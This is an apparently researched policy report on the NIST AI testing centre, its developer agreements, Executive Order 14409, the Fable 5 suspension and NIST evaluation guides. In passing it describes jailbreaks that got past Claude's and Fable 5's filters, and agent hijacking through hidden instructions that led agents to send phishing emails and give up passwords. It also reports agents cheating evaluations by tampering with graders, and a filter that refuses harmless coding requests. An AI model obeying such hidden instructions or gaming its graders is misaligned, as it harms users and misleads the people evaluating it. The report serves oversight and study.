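The third name follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", except in statutes and in documents already issued. According to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive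 Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* describes that definition as covering any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. The order's term would therefore include a spam filter, whereas most writing on the subject uses "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than any human being.

The centre's remit has neither grown nor narrowed to machines that do not exist yet. Apart from the new term, the six tasks in the 2026 text differ from those in the 2025 text by one small edit. The 2025 text twice named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which has long experience in computer security and standards, as the centre's partner in standards work. The 2026 text has "NIST staff" in both places. NIST may have made that edit at any time in the seventeen months between the two texts, and it could reflect only an internal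 reorganisation.

The new vocabulary may still have consequences. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and any changes other statutes would then need. Only Congress can adopt such a definition, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out, and the proposal may never become public. According to Mondaq's analysis, the proposal could affect laws including those that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. A definition limited to the most capable systems might leave part of that work without clear authority, while a broad one would change little.

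### Resting on executive decisions

Congress created NIST and has authorised it to work on AI, but no statute establishes the centre. A commerce secretary created it, and a later secretary renamed it and rewrote its tasks in a press statement. Because the centre rested on the secretary's decision rather than on the order that Trump rescinded in January 2025, it survived the rescission. Future officeholders will decide whether it survives the next change of policy.

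Members of both parties have tried to establish the institute in law. In the summer of 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have done so. In September the House science committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have set up a similar centre at NIST under another name. That October, more than 60 companies and other organisations, including the largest AI developers, asked Congress to pass such legislation before the end of the year. Neither bill reached a final vote, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

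Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the House bill, has continued to push for codification. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported in July 2026 that Obernolte was calling for the centre to become a permanent unit of NIST, so it had not yet been codified at that point. Any bill that the present Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, as the earlier ones did.

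A statute could guarantee that the centre exists, list its tasks and, if Congress chose, require it to publish its results. Congress would still decide the budget every year. The White House could also still remove the director unless the statute said otherwise, because the president can dismiss most heads of executive branch offices at will. To protect the centre against what happened to it in 2026, a bill would need specific clauses on publication and on the director's term.

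### The agreements with developers

The institute signed its first agreements, memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies also agreed to do joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest ways the companies could make their models safer.

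On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists the purposes of the agreements as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements, and giving the government a clear view of AI capabilities and international competition. The emphasis in 2024 had been on advancing the science of safety, but by 2026 the government itself had become a main user of the results.

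The announcement describes the testing in more detail than its predecessor. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, as some have done for the British institute. Tests of these models show what an attacker might get from a model after stealing it or bypassing its safeguards, so a fair assessment of a release also needs a test with the safeguards on.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which some questions require. To judge whether a model has given useful advice on a weapon, the examiner has to know the right answer, and in some fields that answer is secret. Even a list of the questions could help someone build such a weapon. Classified testing seems to conflict with the centre's charter, which gives it the lead on *unclassified* evaluations. The two are consistent if agencies with the necessary secrets run the classified part and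 the centre brings them the model and the testing methods.

Those agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the centre convenes and whose members are experts from across government. They may join evaluations, and they regularly comment on them. The taskforce makes the centre more useful than its budget alone would allow, because the centre can borrow specialists it could not afford to employ. It also means that much of what the centre learns passes through agencies that do not publish.

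By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. If it did them all after the first agreements, it averaged about two a month. The number is hard to interpret because NIST did not list the evaluations or define what counts as one. A week of quick checks on a minor update and two months of work on a new flagship model could each count as one evaluation.

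The charter does not oblige companies to sign agreements or penalise them for leaving. The 2024 and 2026 announcements do not disclose how long the centre gets with a model before release, or whether a developer can object to publication. Any leverage the centre has comes from elsewhere in government. By June 2026 it had an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI products at the point of purchase. NIST linked this work to USAi, a platform where agencies try out AI tools. Developers that want government sales therefore have a reason to cooperate, though the largest earn far more from other customers.

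### Joint tests with the British institute

The most detailed public results for American models date from the end of 2024, when the two institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tasks and compared the new model with models already on the market. They used question sets, tasks that the model had to carry out with software tools, and open-ended probing by experts. Both exercises covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the Claude exercise also covered the model's safeguards.

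The American testers assessed o1's cyberattack skills with 40 public hacking and code-breaking challenges. It solved 18 (45%), while the best of the older models solved 14 (35%). Three of the challenges o1 solved, all in cryptography, were ones no other model in the comparison had solved. This is reasonable evidence that o1 was better at cryptography puzzles, but a lead of four tasks is weak evidence of how much more dangerous it would be if a criminal used it.

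In another American test, Claude had to improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning model. A score of zero meant no improvement, and 100 meant as much improvement as human experts had achieved. Claude averaged 57, compared with 48 for the best of the older models. The testers also tried to get past Claude's built-in protections using publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. In most cases, the jailbreaks worked.

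Both reports appeared after the models had gone on sale, about four weeks later for Claude and two for o1. Customers therefore did not have the results at release, though the developers may have seen them in time to act on them. The institutes also warned that they had limited time and resources, so a longer test might have found more. The reports are still useful because they contain a method, a comparison and a result that another laboratory could try to repeat.

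There is better evidence that American testing has changed a product. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts that covered both the American centre and the British institute. According to OpenAI, the centre's staff found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Each flaw looked harmless alone, but the testers combined the two with a trick that makes an agent act against its user. In about half of their attempts, they could take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, probably because they were ordinary security bugs and not a dangerous capability of the model.

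### Assessments of Chinese models

The centre can test an open-weight model and publish the results without the developer's permission. Since 2025, its named assessments of this kind have included three that covered models from Chinese developers.

In September 2025 the centre published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on nearly all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best model. One American model cost 35% less on average than a DeepSeek model with similar performance.

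The security results attracted more attention. The centre tested for *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that a user's AI agent will read. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated false or misleading claims favouring the Chinese Communist Party about four times as often as the American models did.

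The centre's individual measurements seem sound, even though its charter includes American dominance of international standards. Anyone can download the DeepSeek models, and a result as lopsided as 94% against 8% would be hard to produce by choosing favourable settings. The ratios need more careful reading. If the American models almost never follow a hidden instruction, a few more failures would lower the "12 times" figure considerably. The choice of questions is also political, because the centre has a mandate to look for foreign influence in foreign models but not for the American government's positions in American ones.

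The centre tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. The third assessment covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The British institute has also tested this model. Because the weights are public, the two governments and any interested university can test the same system and compare results. Outsiders cannot check tests of unreleased American models in this way.

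### Directors come and go

Elizabeth Kelly became director of the original institute in February 2024. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* names the senior team that then joined her, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kelly left in February 2025, two weeks into the new administration.

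In April 2026 the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and within days the White House asked him to resign. According to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, the White House had only just realised that he had worked at Anthropic. The company and the administration were in a dispute at the time, and some officials believed that this was the reason for the request. A rule that nobody should test a recent employer's products is defensible, although the people who know how to test frontier models have mostly worked for the companies that build them. But applying such a rule after the appointment looks more like a veto than a policy on conflicts of interest.

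Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who became director of NIST on 30 June, has also served as the centre's acting director.

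### What stopped and what continued

On 5 May the centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in a press release on the Commerce Department's website. By 11 May visitors to the page got an error message, and Reuters could not establish why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). In June the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished Executive Order 14409 on the testing of frontier models, which Trump signed on 2 June (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, in Hindustan Times). The agreements seem to have survived, since Reuters still described Microsoft and xAI in July as companies whose models the centre tests.

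The same article reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had imposed a broader restriction, telling the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the new order into effect. The centre continued testing models internally and working with other agencies. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman responded only with general praise for Cairncross.

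In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", which is too sweeping, at least for the whole period since June. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 after the reported order to stop, and by 24 November NIST's website listed the centre's assessment of it. Either the halt exempted at least one Chinese model, or somebody had relaxed it by then.

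NIST issued a new draft guide on 24 November, so the order to stop publishing assessments has not ended its work on voluntary best practice. Treating guides and assessments differently makes some sense from a security official's point of view, because a guide explains how to test a model, while an assessment may tell an adversary which model to use and what for. The public has mainly lost the centre's findings on American models, and few of those were public before the order. By then the centre had published only a handful of reports from more than 40 evaluations.

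Secrecy is easier to justify for a detailed account of how an unreleased model breaks into networks, which could help attackers, than for a table of scores like the one the centre published for o1. The British institute kept publishing such scores throughout 2026. The halt also removes a benefit that companies cannot supply themselves. Customers have reason to doubt a developer's own safety tests, so even a short government report without technical details would help them.

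### Closer to the White House

In about April 2026, according to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Cairncross and Kratsios (the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy), to help him manage the centre. On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and Kratsios, according to a summary by CNA. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes its decisions on AI.

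The Associated Press followed on 8 November with a slightly different account. Two anonymous former government officials told it that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. The two accounts could describe the same arrangement at different stages. In both, officials who formally work for a measurement agency take direction from the president's staff.

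Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objected that treating model safety as a matter of national security brings secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. If the arrangement is informal, an official could also ask for a change to a report by telephone, leaving Congress no record to examine.

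Others think closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it is short of. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, it did not name the centre among the agencies involved, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. A national-security memorandum in June also left it out. A unit without an advocate in the White House is easy to forget, and its findings may do more good if they reach a decision-maker privately than if they are published online. Britain has taken a similar approach by moving its institute to the Cabinet Office.

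So far the American record supports the critics. By the summer the White House had been involved for several months, and in that time it had removed one director, taken down an announcement and stopped the centre's reports. The centre's budget in November was still $10 million. These events do not prove that anyone has changed a finding, and no one has reported that this happened. The centre was never independent in the way that a court or a central bank is, because the commerce secretary is also a political appointee. But it had been able to rely on NIST's reputation for impartial measurement. A company that receives a bad result, or a foreign government that reads a report on a Chinese model, now has more reason to ask who approved it.

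OpenAI has sided with the centre. In June it called for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities, and it discussed with officials the importance of preserving the centre's powers. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised the unit's sophisticated testing and its relationships with leading companies. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, since a civilian centre that works by voluntary agreement is less likely than security officials to delay a release. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, worried about such delays regardless of who did the testing.

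The centre also competes with private evaluation firms, whose use Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted. Developers can limit these firms' access and end their services. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what role government testing plays if developers are also supposed to hire their own examiners. The centre can answer that it has access to classified knowledge and does not depend on developers for its income. That answer would be more credible if the centre could also publish results that a developer or the White House would prefer to keep private.

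## The US framework for testing models before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, adds a second US arrangement for testing models before release, alongside the US centre's agreements with developers. Security agencies are in charge of the new arrangement, and developers may decline to take part. Ten days after the signing, however, the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict two new Anthropic models, and any company deciding whether to cooperate now has to consider that.

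### What section 3 sets up

The order responded to Claude Mythos Preview and other models that had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An early draft would have made government vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft would have asked for 90 days of government access to each model. Trump abandoned that draft in May, and the final order cut the period to 30 days.

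Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave three departments 60 days to build the process: the Treasury; the Defense Department, acting through its signals intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, and several White House officials. NIST therefore advises on a testing scheme that others run, and the order does not mention the US centre.

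The agencies first develop a classified benchmark of models' ability in cyber operations and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the decision in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others in the Defense Department, but not NIST. The order does not publicly define a covered model. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, wrote that the framework was meant only for a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not for minor updates (Federal News Network, *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, 2026), but the order does not include that limit.

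A developer may choose to ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials must protect the developer's secrets during this time. The developer and the government choose the partners together. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order has no criteria for choosing them.

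The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This clause limits only how officials may read section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws.

### An invented model goes through the process

Suppose a developer is finishing a model called Kestrel and decides to take part.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
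|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer asks the government whether Kestrel is a covered frontier model |
| 18 January | The director of the NSA decides that it is |
| 25 January | The developer gives government testers access |
| 24 February | After 30 days, the developer releases Kestrel to a bank and an electricity company that it chose with the government |
| 10 March | The developer puts Kestrel on general sale |

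Of the periods in the table, the order sets only the 30 days, which are a maximum. The two weeks for the NSA director's decision are a guess, because the order gives no deadline for it. The order leaves the public release date to the developer. Sacks argued that companies can comply without delaying a release because they can run the review alongside their other preparations during the 30 days. He added that government lawyers had told him these were calendar days. His argument works if the decision on coverage arrives while the developer still has other work to do on the model, but a slow decision would delay the release of a finished model.

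The order also has no procedure for a bad result. If testers find on 20 February that Kestrel can break into hospital networks, they can warn the developer, but section 3 does not let them stop the release.

A developer that declines skips the steps in the first four rows. It can sell Kestrel on 4 January without breaking any rule in the order, and the NSA cannot use section 3 to demand the model. The developer gives up the government's help with choosing partners and perhaps some goodwill. It also risks officials using another power.

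### A finished framework that remains unpublished

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, according to a White House official. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the framework itself was unclassified but withheld. The official said the government does not have to publish something just because it is unclassified, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of reporting by Axios.

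OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, but according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, they and Meta had not seen the framework's details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Companies that were not invited would have to decide whether to join without having read the framework.

Some details have leaked. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which also relies on Axios, reports that the framework exempts open-source models, that the government examines other models in secure environments, and that the developer's own employees face limits on using a model during the 30 days. These details need some caution because The Blaze also calls the framework classified, which contradicts Constantin's account.

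The exemption, if it is real, is large. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months in the British institute's cyber tests, so a capability that triggers a review in a closed model could soon appear in an open-weight model that nobody has to submit. A check before release would also be more valuable for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

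By 10 September the White House had still not published the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no sign of when it would. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders could not tell about it, including whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. That question matters to the British institute, which lost access to new models in September at the White House's request.

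### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told government officials about the findings.

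On the evening of 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a government licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including those on its own staff. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported, from a copy seen by Bloomberg, that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

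In his letter, Lutnick relied on export control law rather than Executive Order 14409. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

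Both grounds were new uses of the law. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a customer use software remotely was not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has asked a court to strike down the directive, arguing in part that it exceeds the department's authority.

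On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules and orders.

Anthropic disputed the need for any of this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it used, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The government has offered no public evidence to the contrary.

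The intervention led Anthropic to train a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says researchers from the US centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's testers had a better opinion of the original safeguards than its secretary's letter implied.

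### What "voluntary" means in practice

When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order disclaiming any power to approve models before release.

Several lawyers and policy analysts therefore consider the framework voluntary largely in name. Conner calls it a de facto licensing system. On 8 June, before the letter to Anthropic, Heath (2026) objected in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Mondaq's *License To Model*, another law firm's analysis, describes the framework as dependent on the threat of immediate export controls and reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes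 to comply.

The Anthropic case shows that the government can take a model off the market within hours, using a private letter and a contested reading of the law. The case alone does not prove that the government punishes companies for staying out of the framework, because the framework did not yet exist and Anthropic had not refused anything. The company had worked with the American government and the British institute to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this cooperation did not protect it.

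OpenAI's conduct is better evidence of pressure. On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic's suspension, it began releasing GPT-5.6, but at the government's request only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. It described this as a short-term step while the administration worked out a repeatable process. No published rule required the restriction, which lasted about two weeks. De Mooy (2026) supposes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that companies decide resisting would be worse for them than complying. OpenAI's decision fits that explanation, though the company may also have thought the precaution sensible.

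The order is voluntary in that a company can refuse without violating it. But the government has other ways to stop a release, and the courts have not yet settled the limits of those powers. If the customer's lawsuit succeeds, refusing will become less risky.

This discretion also creates a risk of favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use a role in choosing trusted partners against companies that quarrel with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a dispute, since the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk that spring and the company had sued. Nobody has shown that this influenced the June letter, but the suspicion remains because the government did not explain the order.

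Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute created it and the process was transparent and based on technical facts. Anthropic later promised officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research.

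### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Unlike the framework, which covers what the government may examine, the accord covers how companies supervise themselves. Its commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised to name someone to oversee it. A company that broke its commitments would be embarrassed, but the accord is not legally binding and sets no penalties.

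External auditors could return every year and check whether a company follows its own safety procedures when a release is late or a competitor is ahead, which a 30-day test cannot do. But auditors need agreed criteria to check against, and their findings matter more if people outside the company can read them. A financial audit is useful to investors because the accounting standards and the auditor's opinion are both public. Frontier AI has no comparable accepted standards yet.

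### Objections to a secret threshold

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, examined the framework before it was finished. Its report *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money for the work, and a federal collection of sensitive model details would be an attractive target for spies.

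For now, refusal by the largest developers seems a smaller problem than the order's narrow criteria. OpenAI has submitted a model and Anthropic has promised early access. The criteria are harder to fix by persuasion, because the order's benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. The US centre can test for biological risks under its own agreements, but the NSA's threshold and the 30-day period do not apply under them.

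In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. The director could miss a dangerous model or hold up a harmless one. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards while the agencies keep the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

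These research centres have the necessary clearances and do not depend on AI developers for money, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably be good at spotting a badly designed test but less willing to challenge a decision their main client cared about. Even so, a second technical opinion is better than none, and the main drawback would be the extra time.

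Some secrecy is easy to defend, because developers could use a published benchmark to decide what to train for or which abilities to hide, and foreign intelligence services could learn from it which attacks the NSA worries about. De Mooy accepts that governments may review such models before release, but she distinguishes how they assess a model from the threshold that triggers a review. American export rules have long set simple public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessment have stayed classified. She suggests a similar public threshold for AI, based on computing power or particular capabilities.

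The comparison with encryption is imperfect because anyone can count the bits in a key, whereas a model's score on a hacking test depends on the tools and computing time it gets. A limit based on the computing power used in training would be easier to apply, but it would miss small models that are unexpectedly capable. Still, developers could use a rough public screen to decide when to ask for a review, and reviewers could then use the classified benchmark to make the final decision.

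A public screen would also help with speed, which was Sacks's concern. A company can fit a 30-day review into its schedule only if it can predict whether its model will need one. The arguments for secrecy also do not cover everything the White House has withheld. Hackers would gain little from knowing how officials choose trusted partners, but a company left off the list needs to know how to get on it.

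## How NIST guidance reaches standards bodies

NIST can publish advice on AI on its own, but only private committees can turn that advice into an international standard, and they are free to reject it. By late November 2026, NIST had published or drafted at least eight texts on managing, testing or documenting AI systems. It wrote one of them for SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, but none is known to have become a project there.

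### Who decides the American position

ANSI, the private non-profit that casts the American vote at ISO, accredits private organisations to write standards rather than writing them itself. It relies on committees of American experts to decide how to vote. The committee for AI is INCITS/AI, which the private sector leads. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, expect NIST to be "just one voice among many" in both INCITS/AI and SC 42.

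Congress endorsed this arrangement in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. The act requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies where they can, instead of writing their own. An agency may decline to use an available standard that would conflict with the law or be impractical, but its head must explain the decision to the White House's budget office. The policy saves the government the cost of writing specifications, and companies can sell the same product to federal agencies and other buyers.

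A NIST guide is not a consensus standard, even after months of public comment, because NIST alone decides what to do with the comments. A federal agency buying AI can follow the guide if no consensus standard covers the subject, but once a suitable ISO/IEC standard exists, the agency needs a reason not to use it. Formal adoption by a standards body therefore affects what the government uses, even without a new law.

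### Guidance on managing risk

NIST published its best-known AI guide, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023, ten months before the first institutes were set up. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital buying software to read X-rays, for example, would *govern* by deciding who answers for mistakes and *map* by working out which patients an error could hurt. It would then *measure* how often the software misses a fracture, and *manage* the risk by restricting the software or refusing to buy it. The framework sets no passing score, so two hospitals could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

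The framework is due for revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it. In a status report of March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated on 30 September 2026, lists the framework together with a concept note for a version adapted to critical infrastructure. Deleting those references from the framework would not change its four functions, but a company that uses it as a checklist would have less reason to look for the harms it no longer mentions. The edit also matters outside NIST because some state laws refer to the framework.

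The US centre's first guide, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), concerns the deliberate use of powerful models to cause harm. It sets developers seven objectives: to anticipate how someone might misuse a model, plan how to deal with misuse, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, control the risk before release, respond to misuse afterwards and be open about what they have done. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page of the original institute, lists a second draft with comments due by 15 March 2025. That draft appeared days before the change of administration. NIST does not appear to have finished it, and the March 2026 status report does not mention it.

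Of the centre's guides, AI 800-1 came closest to addressing when a developer should hold a model back. The later guides mostly cover how to measure a model and leave others to decide what to do with the results.

### Guidance on testing

The centre published a first draft of AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmarks, in January 2026. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a computer scores without human help. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, describes guidance in three parts: choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Evaluators should first write down what they want to measure and how someone will use the answer. The method works best for tasks that are structured, easy to check and stable over time, such as programming exercises. It is less suitable for subjective judgements, changing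 conditions, or tests in which a person works with the model.

Comments on the draft closed on 31 March. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers pointed the centre to their work on the reliability of AI agents. An average score can hide unreliability. An agent that scores 80% might solve the same four-fifths of the tasks every time, or it might fail any task one time in five, which is much harder for a user to plan around. EPIC (2026), a digital rights group, reported that it and the other members of a coalition of 18 civil society groups welcomed the effort to make evaluations consistent but wanted civil rights principles included as explicit requirements. The coalition also asked for benchmarks specific to fields such as housing and lending. The centre's mandate leaves out these subjects.

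A companion report, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explains that AI 800-3 distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, or performance on the larger population of similar questions. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and would give the same answers again, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. As an estimate of its generalized accuracy, 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Another model that gets 84 right is therefore better on this benchmark but may not be better at similar questions in general.

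The report also promotes generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can estimate how able each AI model is and how difficult each question is at the same time. In a simple version, if *p* is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*,

where *a* is the AI model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The analyst treats the difficulties as a sample from a larger population, which makes it possible to estimate performance on questions that nobody has asked yet. The approach can measure uncertainty more precisely than a simple average, provided the analyst has chosen the right statistical model. Many evaluators still prefer simpler methods.

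Another report, AI 800-4, covers monitoring after release. NIST based it on workshops with practitioners and a literature review, so it is closer to a survey of current practices and difficulties than to a set of instructions.

The centre has also studied how agents cheat on standardised evaluations to get higher scores, and NIST publishes the results on the centre's research blog. An agent with internet access might look up a published solution or tamper with the program that grades it. The British institute found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, so any future standard for testing agents will probably need a rule about it, such as requiring testers to read a sample of the agent's records before they report a score. The centre has published its findings as research rather than as a draft standard.

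NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a more general draft framework in August, with comments due by 6 October. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation follows four stages to build its own assessment out of "events", much as a decathlon combines ten disciplines. This makes the framework flexible, but the results of two organisations that follow it may not be comparable.

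### The uplift draft as a worked example

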